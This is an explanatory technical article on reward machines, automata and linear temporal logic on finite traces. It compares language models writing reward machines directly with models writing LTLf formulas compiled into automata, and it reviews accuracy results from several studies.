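# Two ways for a language model to produce a reward machine: writing the automaton directly, or writing a temporal-logic formula that is compiled into one

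## Reward machines, automata and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. One way to specify the reward is a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and sets the reward according to what happens at that stage. People used to write reward machines by hand or run algorithms that inferred them from the agent's experience. A large language model can now produce one from a task description in English. It can write the automaton's states and transitions directly, or it can write a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, which another program compiles into an automaton.

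### Why some tasks need memory

In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, each reward depends only on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. Many ordinary tasks do not fit this model. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent observes only its own position, and it earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. An agent that starts one cell to the right of the machine can earn the reward by stepping left onto it, stepping back, and walking two cells down to the office. If it skips the coffee and walks the two cells down, it should earn nothing, but its last move into the office is the same, so no function of position and action can give the correct reward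 in both cases.

Researchers call such rewards non-Markovian because they depend on the history, not just the latest step. A programmer can handle this by adding a "has coffee" entry to the agent's state, but every new task then needs its own addition. A reward machine keeps track of the relevant history in a standard form.

### States, guards and labels

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They revised the definition in a longer paper, *Reward Machines* (2020), which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in 2022. The later version adds terminal states, which end the episode. It also separates a general form, in which each state outputs a whole reward function, from a simple form that outputs numbers. The simple form is enough for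 a task such as "get the key and the card in either order, then reach the door, and never touch the alarm".

The machine's vocabulary is a set P of atomic propositions, each of which is either true or false at each step. The key task needs four: k (the agent picks up the key), c (it picks up the card), d (it is at the door) and a (it touches the alarm). The machine's input at each step is a label, the set of propositions that are true at that step. Four propositions allow 2⁴ = 16 labels, from the empty set to {k, c, d, a}.

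A simple reward machine over P is a tuple ⟨Q, q₀, T, δ, ρ⟩. Q is a finite set of states in which the task is still running. Here they are *nothing*, *key*, *card* and *both*, named for what the agent has collected so far, and the initial state q₀ is *nothing*. T is the set of terminal states, here *done* and *failed*. The transition function δ: Q × 2ᴾ → Q ∪ T takes a state and a label and returns the next state. The reward function ρ: Q × 2ᴾ → ℝ takes the same pair and returns a number, which for the key task is 1 on any transition into *done* and 0 on all others. Other rewards are possible. For example, *Lecture 2*, by Alechina and Logan, gives a reward of −∞ when the agent breaks a rule such as "never touch the alarm".

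Writing out sixteen entries for every state would be tedious, so people draw arrows and mark each with a guard and a reward. The guard is a Boolean condition on the propositions, built with ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not). An arrow from *both* to *done* marked ⟨d ∧ ¬a, 1⟩ covers all four labels that contain d and lack a. Drawings often leave out arrows that return to the same state and give zero reward, as *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) does. For δ to be a function, every label must make exactly one of the guards leaving a state true, counting the guards on omitted arrows.

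That condition is easy to miss when several propositions hold at once. The lecture by Alechina and Logan contains a six-state machine for delivering coffee and mail in either order, the same shape as the key task. Two of the arrows leaving its first state require that no decoration is broken; one also requires coffee and the other mail, so both guards are true on a step with coffee and mail. This causes no problem as long as coffee and mail are in different places. In a related issue, the last arrow of the 2018 coffee machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is at the office, whatever else holds. Toro Icarte and colleagues changed that guard to "at the office and not on a decoration" in the 2020 version, so the agent no longer gets the reward if it is also on a decoration.

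The labels come from a labelling function, which takes the previous state, the action and the new state and returns the set of propositions that hold. The 2018 definition used only the current state. Including the action and the previous state makes it easier to define propositions about change, such as picking something up. In a simulator, the function can be a few lines of code that read the internal state. Labelling camera images is harder. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which occasionally produces wrong labels that can put the machine in the wrong state. The sequence of labels over an episode is the trace. For the successful coffee run above, it is {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, where the first label describes the starting position.

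During training, the agent chooses its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the reward is Markovian again over such pairs, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. The agent can also read the machine, so after each step it can work out what reward it would have received in every other machine state and learn from those imagined steps too. For example, an agent that reaches the office without coffee still learns how to get there.

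### Automata that accept, and formulas about time

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is an older and simpler device. Like a reward machine, it has finitely many states, an initial state, and exactly one next state for each state and input, but it has a set of accepting states instead of rewards. It reads a whole trace and accepts the trace if the last state it reaches is accepting. A DFA therefore gives one yes-or-no answer per trace, while a reward machine gives a number at each step. A DFA is easily converted into a reward machine by giving a reward whenever it enters an accepting state.

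Linear temporal logic, LTL, describes sets of traces with formulas. Computer scientists first proposed it for specifying concurrent programs, which may run forever, and its formulas therefore refer to endless traces. Tasks with an end suit a variant called LTLf, which has the same syntax but applies to finite, non-empty traces. Besides the Boolean connectives it uses four main temporal operators:

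- X φ ("next"): there is a next step, and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step up to the end.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) define these operators exactly in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The steps of a trace are numbered from 0 to *last*. φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, and φ is true at every step m with i ≤ m < j. X φ is true at step i if i < *last* and φ is true at step i + 1. F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

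"Until" is false if its second part never becomes true, so ¬d U k already implies that the agent eventually gets the key. The first part need not hold at the step when the second becomes true, so ¬d U k allows key and door to occur in the same step. F and G include the present step.

Some formulas also change meaning when the trace is finite. X φ is always false at the last step, so LTLf also has a weak next, N φ, defined as ¬X ¬φ, which is always true there. On an infinite trace, G F d means that the agent keeps returning to the door forever, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that d holds at the last step.

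### The key, the card and the door

What should happen if the agent wanders past the door before it has both items? Perhaps nothing: the visit does not count, and the agent can come back later. The formula for this reading is

F(k ∧ F d) ∧ F(c ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬a

The formula is true when the agent gets the key and is at the door then or later, does the same with the card, and never touches the alarm. The two door visits can be different, but the later one comes after both pickups, so a single visit always suffices. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho et al., 2019) uses a formula of this form, without the alarm clause, for a bridge-building task in a Minecraft-like grid, where the agent gathers wood and iron in either order and then uses the factory.

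Or perhaps an early visit ruins the attempt, as it would if the door had a guard who calls the police. Then the formula is

(¬d U k) ∧ (¬d U c) ∧ F d ∧ G ¬a

The agent stays away from the door until it has both the key and the card, eventually reaches the door, and never touches the alarm.

The English sentence fits both. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, describe the same problem for a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the office. They note that an expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which still allows the robot to enter the office first if it returns there after visiting the kitchen. Adding ¬office U kitchen rules this out. Most of the 441 real mission requirements they collected were ambiguous in some way.

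The two readings of the key task give automata with the same six states. The table lists every transition out of the four states in which the task is still running. Every row except the first applies only when the agent does not touch the alarm.

| State | Condition on the label | Next state if an early visit is ignored | Next state if an early visit is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| any of the four | a | failed | failed |
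| nothing | ¬k ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d | nothing | nothing |
| nothing | k ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d | key | key |
| nothing | ¬k ∧ c ∧ ¬d | card | card |
| nothing | k ∧ c ∧ ¬d | both | both |
| nothing | k ∧ c ∧ d | done | done |
| nothing | ¬k ∧ ¬c ∧ d | **nothing** | **failed** |
| nothing | k ∧ ¬c ∧ d | **key** | **failed** |
| nothing | ¬k ∧ c ∧ d | **card** | **failed** |
| key | ¬c ∧ ¬d | key | key |
| key | c ∧ ¬d | both | both |
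| key | c ∧ d | done | done |
| key | ¬c ∧ d | **key** | **failed** |
| card | ¬k ∧ ¬d | card | card |
| card | k ∧ ¬d | both | both |
| card | k ∧ d | done | done |
| card | ¬k ∧ d | **card** | **failed** |
| both | ¬d | both | both |
| both | d | done | done |

The two automata differ only in the five rows in bold. In each of these rows, the agent is at the door without everything it needs. The first automaton moves as if d were absent from the label, and the second goes to *failed*. On the trace {d}, {k}, {}, {c}, {d}, the first passes through *nothing*, *key*, *key* and *both* to *done* and gives a reward of 1 at the fifth step. The second goes to *failed* at the first step, which ends the episode with a reward of 0.

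We can check the rows with several propositions against the formulas. Suppose the agent gets the key and then reaches the card and door on the same step, giving the trace {k}, {c, d}. F(c ∧ F d) is true, because F includes the present and d holds on the same step as c. ¬d U c is also true, because d is false on every step before c holds. Both automata therefore go from *key* to *done*. For the same reasons, the label {k, c, d} on the first step takes both from *nothing* straight to *done*. If the first label is {k, d}, the first formula can still be satisfied by getting the card and visiting the door on that step or later, so its automaton moves to *key*. The second formula can no longer be satisfied, because ¬d U c is false if the agent is at the door on that step without the card. In the state *both*, a label such as {d, a} leads to *failed* under either reading, so the guard on the winning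 arrow has to be d ∧ ¬a. With d alone as the guard, an agent that reached the door and set off the alarm in one move would be rewarded.

The phrase "then reach the door" is also ambiguous about whether the door may be reached in the same step. The formula F(k ∧ X F d) requires a strictly later visit.

The DFA and the reward machine differ slightly after the successful visit. G ¬a covers the entire trace, including any steps after that visit, so a DFA for either formula stays in *done* on labels without a and moves to *failed* on labels with a. It then stays in *failed* on every label. The reward machine stops at *done*, so a later alarm has no effect on it.

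### When two specifications are the same

Two formulas are equivalent if the same traces satisfy them, and two DFAs are equivalent if they accept the same traces. Equivalence is stricter for reward machines, which must give the same reward at every step of every trace. A formula and a DFA are equivalent if the DFA accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. *DeepDFA* (2026) states that every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, a result that *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) credits to De Giacomo and Vardi.

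Equivalent formulas can look quite different. In the first reading, "either order" is written as F(k ∧ F d) ∧ F(c ∧ F d), but it could also be written as F(k ∧ F(c ∧ F d)) ∨ F(c ∧ F(k ∧ F d)), which joins the two orders with "or". Alechina and Logan write their coffee-and-mail task in that style. Exactly the same traces satisfy both formulas. The two readings of the key task, however, are not equivalent. Every trace that satisfies the second reading also satisfies the first, but the trace {d}, {k}, {c}, {d} satisfies only the first.

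Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that several different reward machines can encode the same reward function for a given environment, because they differ only on traces that cannot occur there. This is true of the two versions of the coffee machine as long as no cell holds both an office and a decoration. Similarly, if the only way to the door is through a gate that needs both key and card, the agent cannot visit the door early, so it makes no difference which reading the machine follows.

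### The two routes

In the direct approach, the language model writes the states and transitions itself, in effect producing the table above. For example, in *ARM-FM* (2025), a model builds a reward machine and the code for its labelling functions from a description of UnlockToUnlock, a task in the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. Li and colleagues show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 can also turn English descriptions of rewards into reward machines without worked examples.

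On the formula route, the model writes a one-line formula, such as either of the two for the key task, and a compiler turns it into an automaton. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) translates navigation commands into such formulas. One of its templates, "ordered visit", combines F and U as the second reading does. The example command for that template is to find the gift shop, but not until you have found the currency exchange, which explicitly rules out visiting the gift shop early. The key-card-door sentence has no "not until", so a model has to pick a reading whether it writes the formula or the automaton.

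## How a language model writes the automaton directly, and how often it is right

A language model returns text, so writing the automaton directly requires a text format for reward machines that a program can parse. The prompt has to specify this format as well as the task. Li and colleagues use a short prompt with four parts: instructions about the output, a two-sentence description of the environment, a list of propositions with a one-line meaning for each, and the task in English.

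### From prompt to machine

The model writes one tuple (i, j, φ, r) per line, each describing an arrow from state i to state j with guard φ and reward r. State 1 is always the initial state, and state 0 is the only terminal state. Guards use "!" for "not", "&" for "and", and "|" for "or", and must be in disjunctive normal form, which means "and" clauses joined by "or". The list omits self-loops (arrows back to the same state) with zero reward.

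In this format, the key task takes thirteen lines if early visits to the door do not count. State 1 is *nothing*, state 2 is *key*, state 3 is *card* and state 4 is *both*.

```
(1, 0, a, 0)
(1, 2, k & !c & !a, 0)
(1, 3, !k & c & !a, 0)
(1, 4, k & c & !d & !a, 0)
(1, 0, k & c & d & !a, 1)
(2, 0, a, 0)
(2, 4, c & !d & !a, 0)
(2, 0, c & d & !a, 1)
(3, 0, a, 0)
(3, 4, k & !d & !a, 0)
(3, 0, k & d & !a, 1)
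(4, 0, a, 0)
(4, 0, d & !a, 1)
```

*Done* and *failed* are both state 0 here, and they differ only in the reward on the arrow. If an early visit makes the attempt fail, five lines change. The first becomes (1, 0, a | d & !k | d & !c, 0), the alarm lines for states 2 and 3 gain a similar clause, and the second and third lines gain "& !d".

Parac and Ardon use nearly the same tuples but have two terminal states, uA for accepting and uR for rejecting. They need both because, in their definition, a reward depends only on the two states an arrow connects, so success and failure cannot end in the same state. A task that repeats forever has no accepting state, and the last arrow of its cycle leads back to the start and gives a reward of 1.

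A short program can read such a list by splitting each line into its four fields and evaluating the guards for every state and label. If exactly one guard is true, its arrow gives the next state and the reward. If none is true, the machine stays in the same state and the reward is 0. If two are true and lead to different states, the list does not define a reward machine, and the program can report the conflict. This would happen in state 2 if the model omitted the "!d" in (2, 4, c & !d & !a, 0), because a label with both card and door would then satisfy two guards.

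A forgotten line is harder to notice. Without (3, 4, k & !d & !a, 0), the list still parses, because a missing arrow looks the same as an omitted self-loop. But an agent that picks up the card first can then succeed only by getting the key on the same step it reaches the door. A format that requires every transition to be listed makes such omissions detectable, but the output is longer. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) requires a DFA in JSON, a common data format, with a next state for every combination of state and input. For the key task, with six states and 16 labels, that would be 96 entries.

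*ARM-FM* replaces guards with named events. The model lists the states, then transitions such as `(u0, has_key) -> u1`, then all nonzero rewards. Each state has an `else` line that covers all events that do not matter there. The model also chooses the propositions, because each event name is the name of a Python function that the model writes in a second request. These functions inspect the simulator and return true or false. For example, `has_key` checks whether the agent is carrying an object of type "key".

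One of its machines is for DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The machine has four states and gives a reward of 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the open door and 1 for the goal. It subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key before opening the door. Event names make such a machine easy to read but are less exact than guards. For example, the machine for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, has one arrow out of its first state for being near the object and another for having grasped it. A gripper that holds an object is presumably also near it, and the format has no rule for which arrow to follow when both events hold.

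### Automata as advice

In an early system, described in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a DFA in stages. This DFA did not set the reward. They told the model that it was an expert in American traffic rules and asked how to turn right at an intersection. They then asked it to match each step of its answer to a given list of propositions and actions, and finally to name the states and transitions. Their conversion procedure adds one state per step and makes the last one accepting, so the result is effectively a chain. For more complex tasks, they added several example DFAs to the prompt, and these could come from unrelated tasks.

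The LARL-RM algorithm treats the DFA as a guess about which traces can earn a reward. The agent has to infer the reward machine from experience, so a solver looks for the smallest machine that fits the rewards so far. The DFA narrows this search because the machine may not give a positive reward on any trace that the DFA rejects. If the agent earns a reward on such a trace, the DFA was wrong, and LARL-RM adds the trace to the prompt and requests a new DFA. It can do this a fixed number of times, after which it learns without the language model.

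Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues had a language model write DFAs for two driving tasks. In the second, any route to intersection b earned the reward, but the model's first DFA required the car to pass intersection J on the way. After a counterexample, the model's revised DFA required only b, with a green light and no cars or pedestrians in the way. Overall, learning converged 30% faster with the model's DFAs than without them. When the researchers turned off revisions, a wrong DFA could slow learning.

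These curves average five runs each, and the paper doesn't report how often GPT-3.5-Turbo's automata were correct. The researchers seem not to have expected much accuracy, since their proof that LARL-RM eventually finds the best policy assumes that the language model may give the worst possible advice.

### Four tasks on a small grid

By 2025, models could write the reward machine itself. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o3 four tasks in GeoGrid, an 8-by-8 grid with a triangle and a circle in each of three colours:

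- Sequence: visit the red, green and blue triangles in that order.
- Loop: do the same over and over, with a reward for each round.
- Safety: visit a red, a green and a blue object in that order, and never step on a triangle.
- Logic: visit all six objects, both red ones before any blue one and both blue ones before any green one.

Each model wrote each machine five times, and the researchers checked every machine by hand against the description. o3 was right all 20 times, and its machines had the same structure as the researchers' own. GPT-4o was right in all 15 runs of Sequence, Loop and Safety but wrong in all five runs of Logic. Each of those five machines had one wrong transition, which changed the rewards.

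Logic needs a much larger machine than the others. The agent can take the triangle or the circle of a colour first, so each of the three colours has two half-finished states and one finished state. Adding the initial state gives 10 states. Each colour has four arrows for progress, and six more arrows end the episode when the agent goes to a later colour too soon, for a total of 18 arrows. Li and colleagues report the same totals for their solution. GPT-4o was therefore one arrow away from a perfect score on Logic, but it got zero because the test counted only machines that were entirely correct.

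The descriptions also left little to interpret. The one for Logic is four sentences long and specifies that the episode ends with a reward of 0 if the agent reaches any object out of order. The key task leaves open what happens in that case. The test therefore measures whether a model can write a machine that the description fully determines, and it provides little evidence about how a model would interpret a vaguer description.

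### One machine or several

Parac and Ardon ran a larger test with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. They reused the four GeoGrid tasks, with shorter descriptions, and added eight others. Four of the new tasks are for a robot arm that handles a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube, and the other four are set in a 3D room where the agent picks up boxes and balls. The model wrote each machine ten times with each of two prompts. With the "monolithic" prompt, it had to write a single machine for the whole task. With the "decomposed" prompt, it had to write a separate machine for each sub-goal that the agent can pursue independently.

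A program then combines the separate machines by taking their cross-product. Each state of the combined machine is a tuple with one state from every part. All parts read the same label at each step, and the combined machine accepts once all of them have accepted. The key task, for instance, splits into "the key, then the door" and "the card, then the door". In Parac and Ardon's notation, where "~" means not, the first part is:

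```
(u0, uR, a, 0)
(u0, u1, k & ~d & ~a, 0)
(u0, uA, k & d & ~a, 1)
(u1, uR, a, 0)
(u1, uA, d & ~a, 1)
```

The second part is the same with c in place of k. Together the two parts take ten lines instead of thirteen, and five of the ten are nearly a copy of the other five. Both parts need the alarm lines. If only the first part had them, an agent could complete that part by taking the key to the door, then set off the alarm on its way to the card without failing. The program works out combinations such as "has the card, and has already been to the door with the key", so the model doesn't have to.

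The table shows the number of correct machines. The researchers supplied the propositions for the first two columns of results, and the model wrote its own for the last column.

| Task | Decomposed | Monolithic | Decomposed, own propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all four tasks | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Robot arm: open drawer and window | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Robot arm: close and lock both | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
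| Robot arm: cube in drawer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Robot arm: cube in drawer, window open | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3D room: Sequence | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3D room: Logic | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 3D room: Safety | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3D room: ball, box, ball | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **All tasks** | **120 of 120** | **87 of 120** | **114 of 120** |

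Of the 33 failures with the monolithic prompt, 30 come from three robot-arm tasks. Parac and Ardon point out that the arm can complete these tasks in several orders. That is probably only part of the reason, since Logic also allows several orders and the model nearly always got it right. In the robot-arm tasks, progress can also be undone. An open drawer can close and a lock can engage again, and the prompt requires an arrow back for each such loss. In the first of the three tasks, the drawer and the window can each be locked, unlocked or open, which makes nine combinations with arrows in both directions between them. When the arm only has to put the cube in the drawer, there is a single chain of steps, and the model wrote all ten machines correctly.

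With the monolithic prompt, Gemma-4-31B also solved Logic on the grid, the task on which GPT-4o always failed, ten times out of ten. Parac and Ardon's prompt contains far more guidance than GPT-4o received, so the results are not a clean comparison of the two models. Among other things, the prompt requires that no label satisfy two guards in the same state and that the last pickup lead straight to the accepting state. For the 3D room, it adds that a task with a strict order must reject every pickup other than the next one, which settles in advance what happens when the agent does things too early. A user who typed only the task might see a lower score.

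Parac and Ardon counted a machine as correct if it had the same minimal accepting label sequences, up to length 15, as a machine written by an expert. This check ignores differences in the rewards along the way. They also do not define "minimal". If it means that no step can be left out, the check would treat the two readings of the key task as equal whenever the key, the card and the door are in different places, because every label sequence that distinguishes them includes a wasted visit to the door.

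Ten runs of one task show how consistent the model is on that task, but predicting its success on a new task depends more on how many different tasks were tested. If the 12 tasks were a random sample of some larger class, success on all 12 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on as many as 22% of the class. For o3's four successes, the limit is 53%. However, researchers do not pick tasks at random. Combining the two tests also adds less evidence than it seems to, because they share the four GeoGrid tasks. The agents in the Parac and Ardon paper provide no extra evidence, because they trained on the expert-written machines.

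### When the model also chooses the propositions

In some tests, the researchers supplied the propositions. For the last column of the table, the model first read all the task descriptions for an environment and wrote one list of propositions for them. In GeoGrid it chose six, one for each object, whereas the researchers had used three colours and two shapes. In every run, the list covered everything the tasks needed.

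The six failures that followed were all malformed machines, including some in which a label satisfied two conflicting guards. A parser can detect such a conflict without knowing anything about the task, so a program could ask the model to try again. The count of 114 depends partly on the model's own translations, because Parac and Ardon had it translate its propositions into formulas over theirs to compare machines with different vocabularies.

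In *ARM-FM*, where the language model also writes the labelling code, a generator model and a critic model work in a loop. The generator writes a machine, and the critic uses a checklist to assess whether it has as few states as possible, whether it penalises lost progress, whether the agent could collect rewards without making progress, and whether the order of the states fits the mission. The critic then either lists fixes, which the generator uses to revise the machine, or reports that no changes are needed. A second pair of prompts does the same for the Python functions. Three rounds were enough for DoorKey. A person can replace the critic in any round, and people did so for some of the tasks.

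The critic reads the machine but does not run it, and structural errors can survive the loop, at least in the published versions. The machine for Craftium, a Minecraft-like game, declares four states but uses a fifth. It is supposed to reward wood, stone, iron and diamond, in that order, but three of the four rewards are attached to transitions that do not exist. As written, it would give a reward of 0.25 for the wood and nothing after that. The agent did learn to mine diamonds, so the program that ran may have looked up rewards by event name, or the researchers may have used a corrected version. A few lines of code would catch both the undeclared state and the misattached rewards.

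*ARM-FM* compared models of different sizes on 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, which generates grid tasks from a small formal language of goals and rules. In one task, placing a blue pyramid next to a purple square creates a red circle, which the agent then has to move to a green goal. Open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote the machines, the code and a short instruction for each state. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether the results were correct. Larger models, such as Qwen3-32B, produced fully correct answers much more often than small ones. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than at writing the code.

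Using a model as the judge makes it practical to check 1,000 machines. But the judge has to follow every arrow by reading, much as the generator had to in writing them, and the paper does not report how often its verdicts were right. A judge that overlooked one wrong arrow in a ten-state machine would have passed all five of GPT-4o's attempts at Logic. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their scores if the judge makes about the same mistakes with all of them. That may not hold, because the judge comes from the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest models in the test. Since XLand-MiniGrid defines its goals and rules formally, a program could in principle have tested the machines in the simulator.

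### Less familiar automata

Sequences, loops and things to avoid are common patterns, and a model may have seen many automata for them during training. Shelat and colleagues tested whether models can build automata for patterns they are unlikely to have seen. Their problems concern strings of letters, with no agent or environment. The model receives either an English description or a regular expression and has to return a DFA that accepts exactly the matching strings. In these expressions, "+" means "or" and "\*" means "repeated any number of times".

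Ninety of the problems came from textbooks and course websites, and another 180 were new. The researchers composed 60 of the new ones by hand, combining conditions that rarely occur together, and derived 120 regular expressions from randomly generated automata. They tested three models from 2025, all of which had first answered 50 questions about automata theory correctly.

| Model | Published problems | New problems | New problems, with four construction methods |
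|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.67% | 24.10% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85.0% | 29.33% | 54.00% |
| Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | 89.5% | 59.12% | no score (timeouts) |

The last column gives the scores for a prompt that led the model through four standard ways of constructing a DFA. This helped Gemini a great deal and GPT-5.1 only slightly. A prompt to think step by step lowered all three scores by four to seven points, but it required the models to think internally and print only the JSON, so this did not test written reasoning.

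In one pair of problems, all three models solved the published problem but failed the new one. The published problem was to build a DFA for strings over a and b in which the third-to-last letter is a. The new problem requires an a in fourth-to-last place and forbids "bb" before any a. Gemini's DFA for the new problem accepts "aaa", which has only three letters.

Many of the errors began with a misreading of the expression. A model took a\*(a+b)(a+b)\*a to mean "ends in a" and missed that the string needs at least one letter before the final a. In other cases, a model correctly described the language as strings ending in "ab" but then built the automaton for "ba". Models also handled each piece of an expression correctly but lost a condition when they joined the pieces. Similarly, the model that failed to write the monolithic robot-arm machines could write each of their parts.

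Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on memorised patterns. But the new problems were also harder. The researchers rated 74 of them as hard, which for the regular expressions meant deep nesting and DFAs with 13 or more states, so part of the drop may come from size alone. The exact percentages also call for some caution, because 20.67% of 180 problems would be 37.2 problems, so the scores must have been calculated from a different total. A different total would not explain a drop of 30 to 64 points. Few people would ask an agent to do anything as tangled as these expressions, so the failure rates should not be read as failure rates for reward machines.

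The researchers also gave the models up to three hints on each problem they got wrong. The first hint listed strings that the DFA wrongly accepted or rejected, the second described roughly where the error was, and the third identified the exact mistake, such as a missing transition. On easy problems, every model eventually corrected all its automata, most often after the first hint. On hard problems, between 39% and 54% of the automata were still wrong after the third hint.

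## How a language model writes a temporal-logic formula, and how often it is right

On the formula route, the model leaves the states and transitions to a compiler. For the key task it writes one line instead of thirteen tuples:

```
F(k & F d) & F(c & F d) & G !a
```

The model can write the formula without listing what happens when the agent picks up the card first, or reaches the door and the alarm in the same step, but it must choose the right operators and nest them correctly. One misplaced bracket can change which traces count as a success.

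Programs that translate English into temporal logic are older than large language models. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, divide them into three generations. The earliest parsed a restricted form of English or matched sentences to common patterns. Later, researchers trained neural networks on pairs of sentences and formulas, and most now use large language models. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's Codex to translate sentences piece by piece so that a user could correct the pieces. Before any correction, Codex translated 44.4% of 36 difficult sentences correctly. NL2TL (2023) used GPT-3.5 to replace the phrases that describe propositions with placeholders, and a smaller trained model, T5, to translate the rest.

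### Lifting, translation and grounding

A translator has to find the phrases that describe propositions, work out how the sentence relates them in time, and match them to names in the environment. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, call these steps lifting, translation and grounding. For the key task they look like this:

```
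Sentence:  Get the key and the card in either order, then reach
           the door, and never touch the alarm.
Lifted:    prop_1 and prop_2 in either order, then prop_3,
           and never prop_4.
Formula:   F(prop_1 & F prop_3) & F(prop_2 & F prop_3) & G !prop_4
Grounded:  F(k & F d) & F(c & F d) & G !a
```

Lifting makes sentences from different domains look alike, since "prop_1, then prop_3" could be about rooms or traffic lights. A translation model therefore needs fewer examples from each domain. Grounding then replaces the placeholders with the names the labelling function uses. If the prompt already lists the propositions, a large model can do all of this in one step.

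NL2TL has a chat model rewrite the sentence with placeholders, and the model may also change other words. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o dropped the word "eventually", which the translator needed. The paper's own system, GraFT, uses a small model, BERT, to number each word instead of rewriting the sentence. A word that belongs to a proposition gets that proposition's number, and every other word gets 0. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the words "asset" and "it" get the same number. In the key sentence, "then" and "never" would get 0 and stay where they are. On 1,000 sentences from each of three datasets, BERT lifted between 97% and nearly 100% correctly, compared with 87% to 96% for GPT-4.

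Lifting can also put part of the logic inside a proposition. If "never touch the alarm" becomes a single proposition, the formula has no G and no negation, and the labelling function has to evaluate a claim about more than one moment. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, found that several models treated "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" as one proposition instead of two negated ones. The models did this mostly when the prompt gave little guidance.

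Grounding, which matches each phrase to the right name, had the lowest scores in VLTL-Bench, a benchmark built by English, Walker and colleagues. The benchmark has three sets of over 7,000 sentences each, about a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue, all generated from 43 templates. The phrases that GPT-4.1-mini lifted overlapped with the correct ones by 93% to 97% on average. A trained T5 model translated 100% of the sentences correctly when they were perfectly lifted. But the best GPT models grounded every phrase correctly in only 69% of the search-and-rescue sentences, 51% of the traffic sentences and 13% of the warehouse sentences.

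These results probably make grounding look harder than it is for reward machines. In the warehouse, "the long chair" has to become `bench`, and "the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become `wine_glass`. The prompt lists the actions but not the item names, so the model has to guess the names. A prompt for a reward machine usually lists all the propositions, as Li and colleagues' does.

The benchmark's end-to-end scores, between 46% and 60% for the best system, may overstate how often its formulas are correct. Each sentence comes with one trace that satisfies the correct formula and one that violates it. The end-to-end scores are almost identical to the share of formulas that classified both traces correctly, so the researchers probably scored them that way. That would explain how the warehouse could score 46% end to end when only 13% of its sentences had every name right. Two traces are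 a weak test because many wrong formulas also classify both correctly.

### Prompts with examples

The simplest method is to describe the task in a prompt. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, list the permitted operators, tell the model to keep the proposition names as they are, and ask for nothing but the formula. A longer version of the prompt adds six pairs of sentences and formulas. Two of them cover most of what the key task needs:

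```
Eventually prop_1 holds, and after that eventually prop_2 holds.
F (prop_1 & F (prop_2))

prop_1 must never occur.
G (!prop_1)
```

The key sentence leaves open whether an early visit to the door is allowed, but a model that copies the pattern of the first pair will write the formula that allows it.

The six examples raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 4 percentage points across five models, on a test of 5,900 pairs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, went from 67.7% to 69.0%, and GPT-5.5 went from 62.8% to 66.8%. A formula counted as correct if Spot, a program for working with temporal logic and automata, found it equivalent to the reference formula.

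Danso and colleagues tried a different output format. The model builds the formula as a nested Python expression with one constructor for each operator, and a program converts the result into ordinary notation. The key task would look roughly like this:

```
And(And(Eventually(And(k, Eventually(d))),
        Eventually(And(c, Eventually(d)))),
    Always(Not(a)))
```

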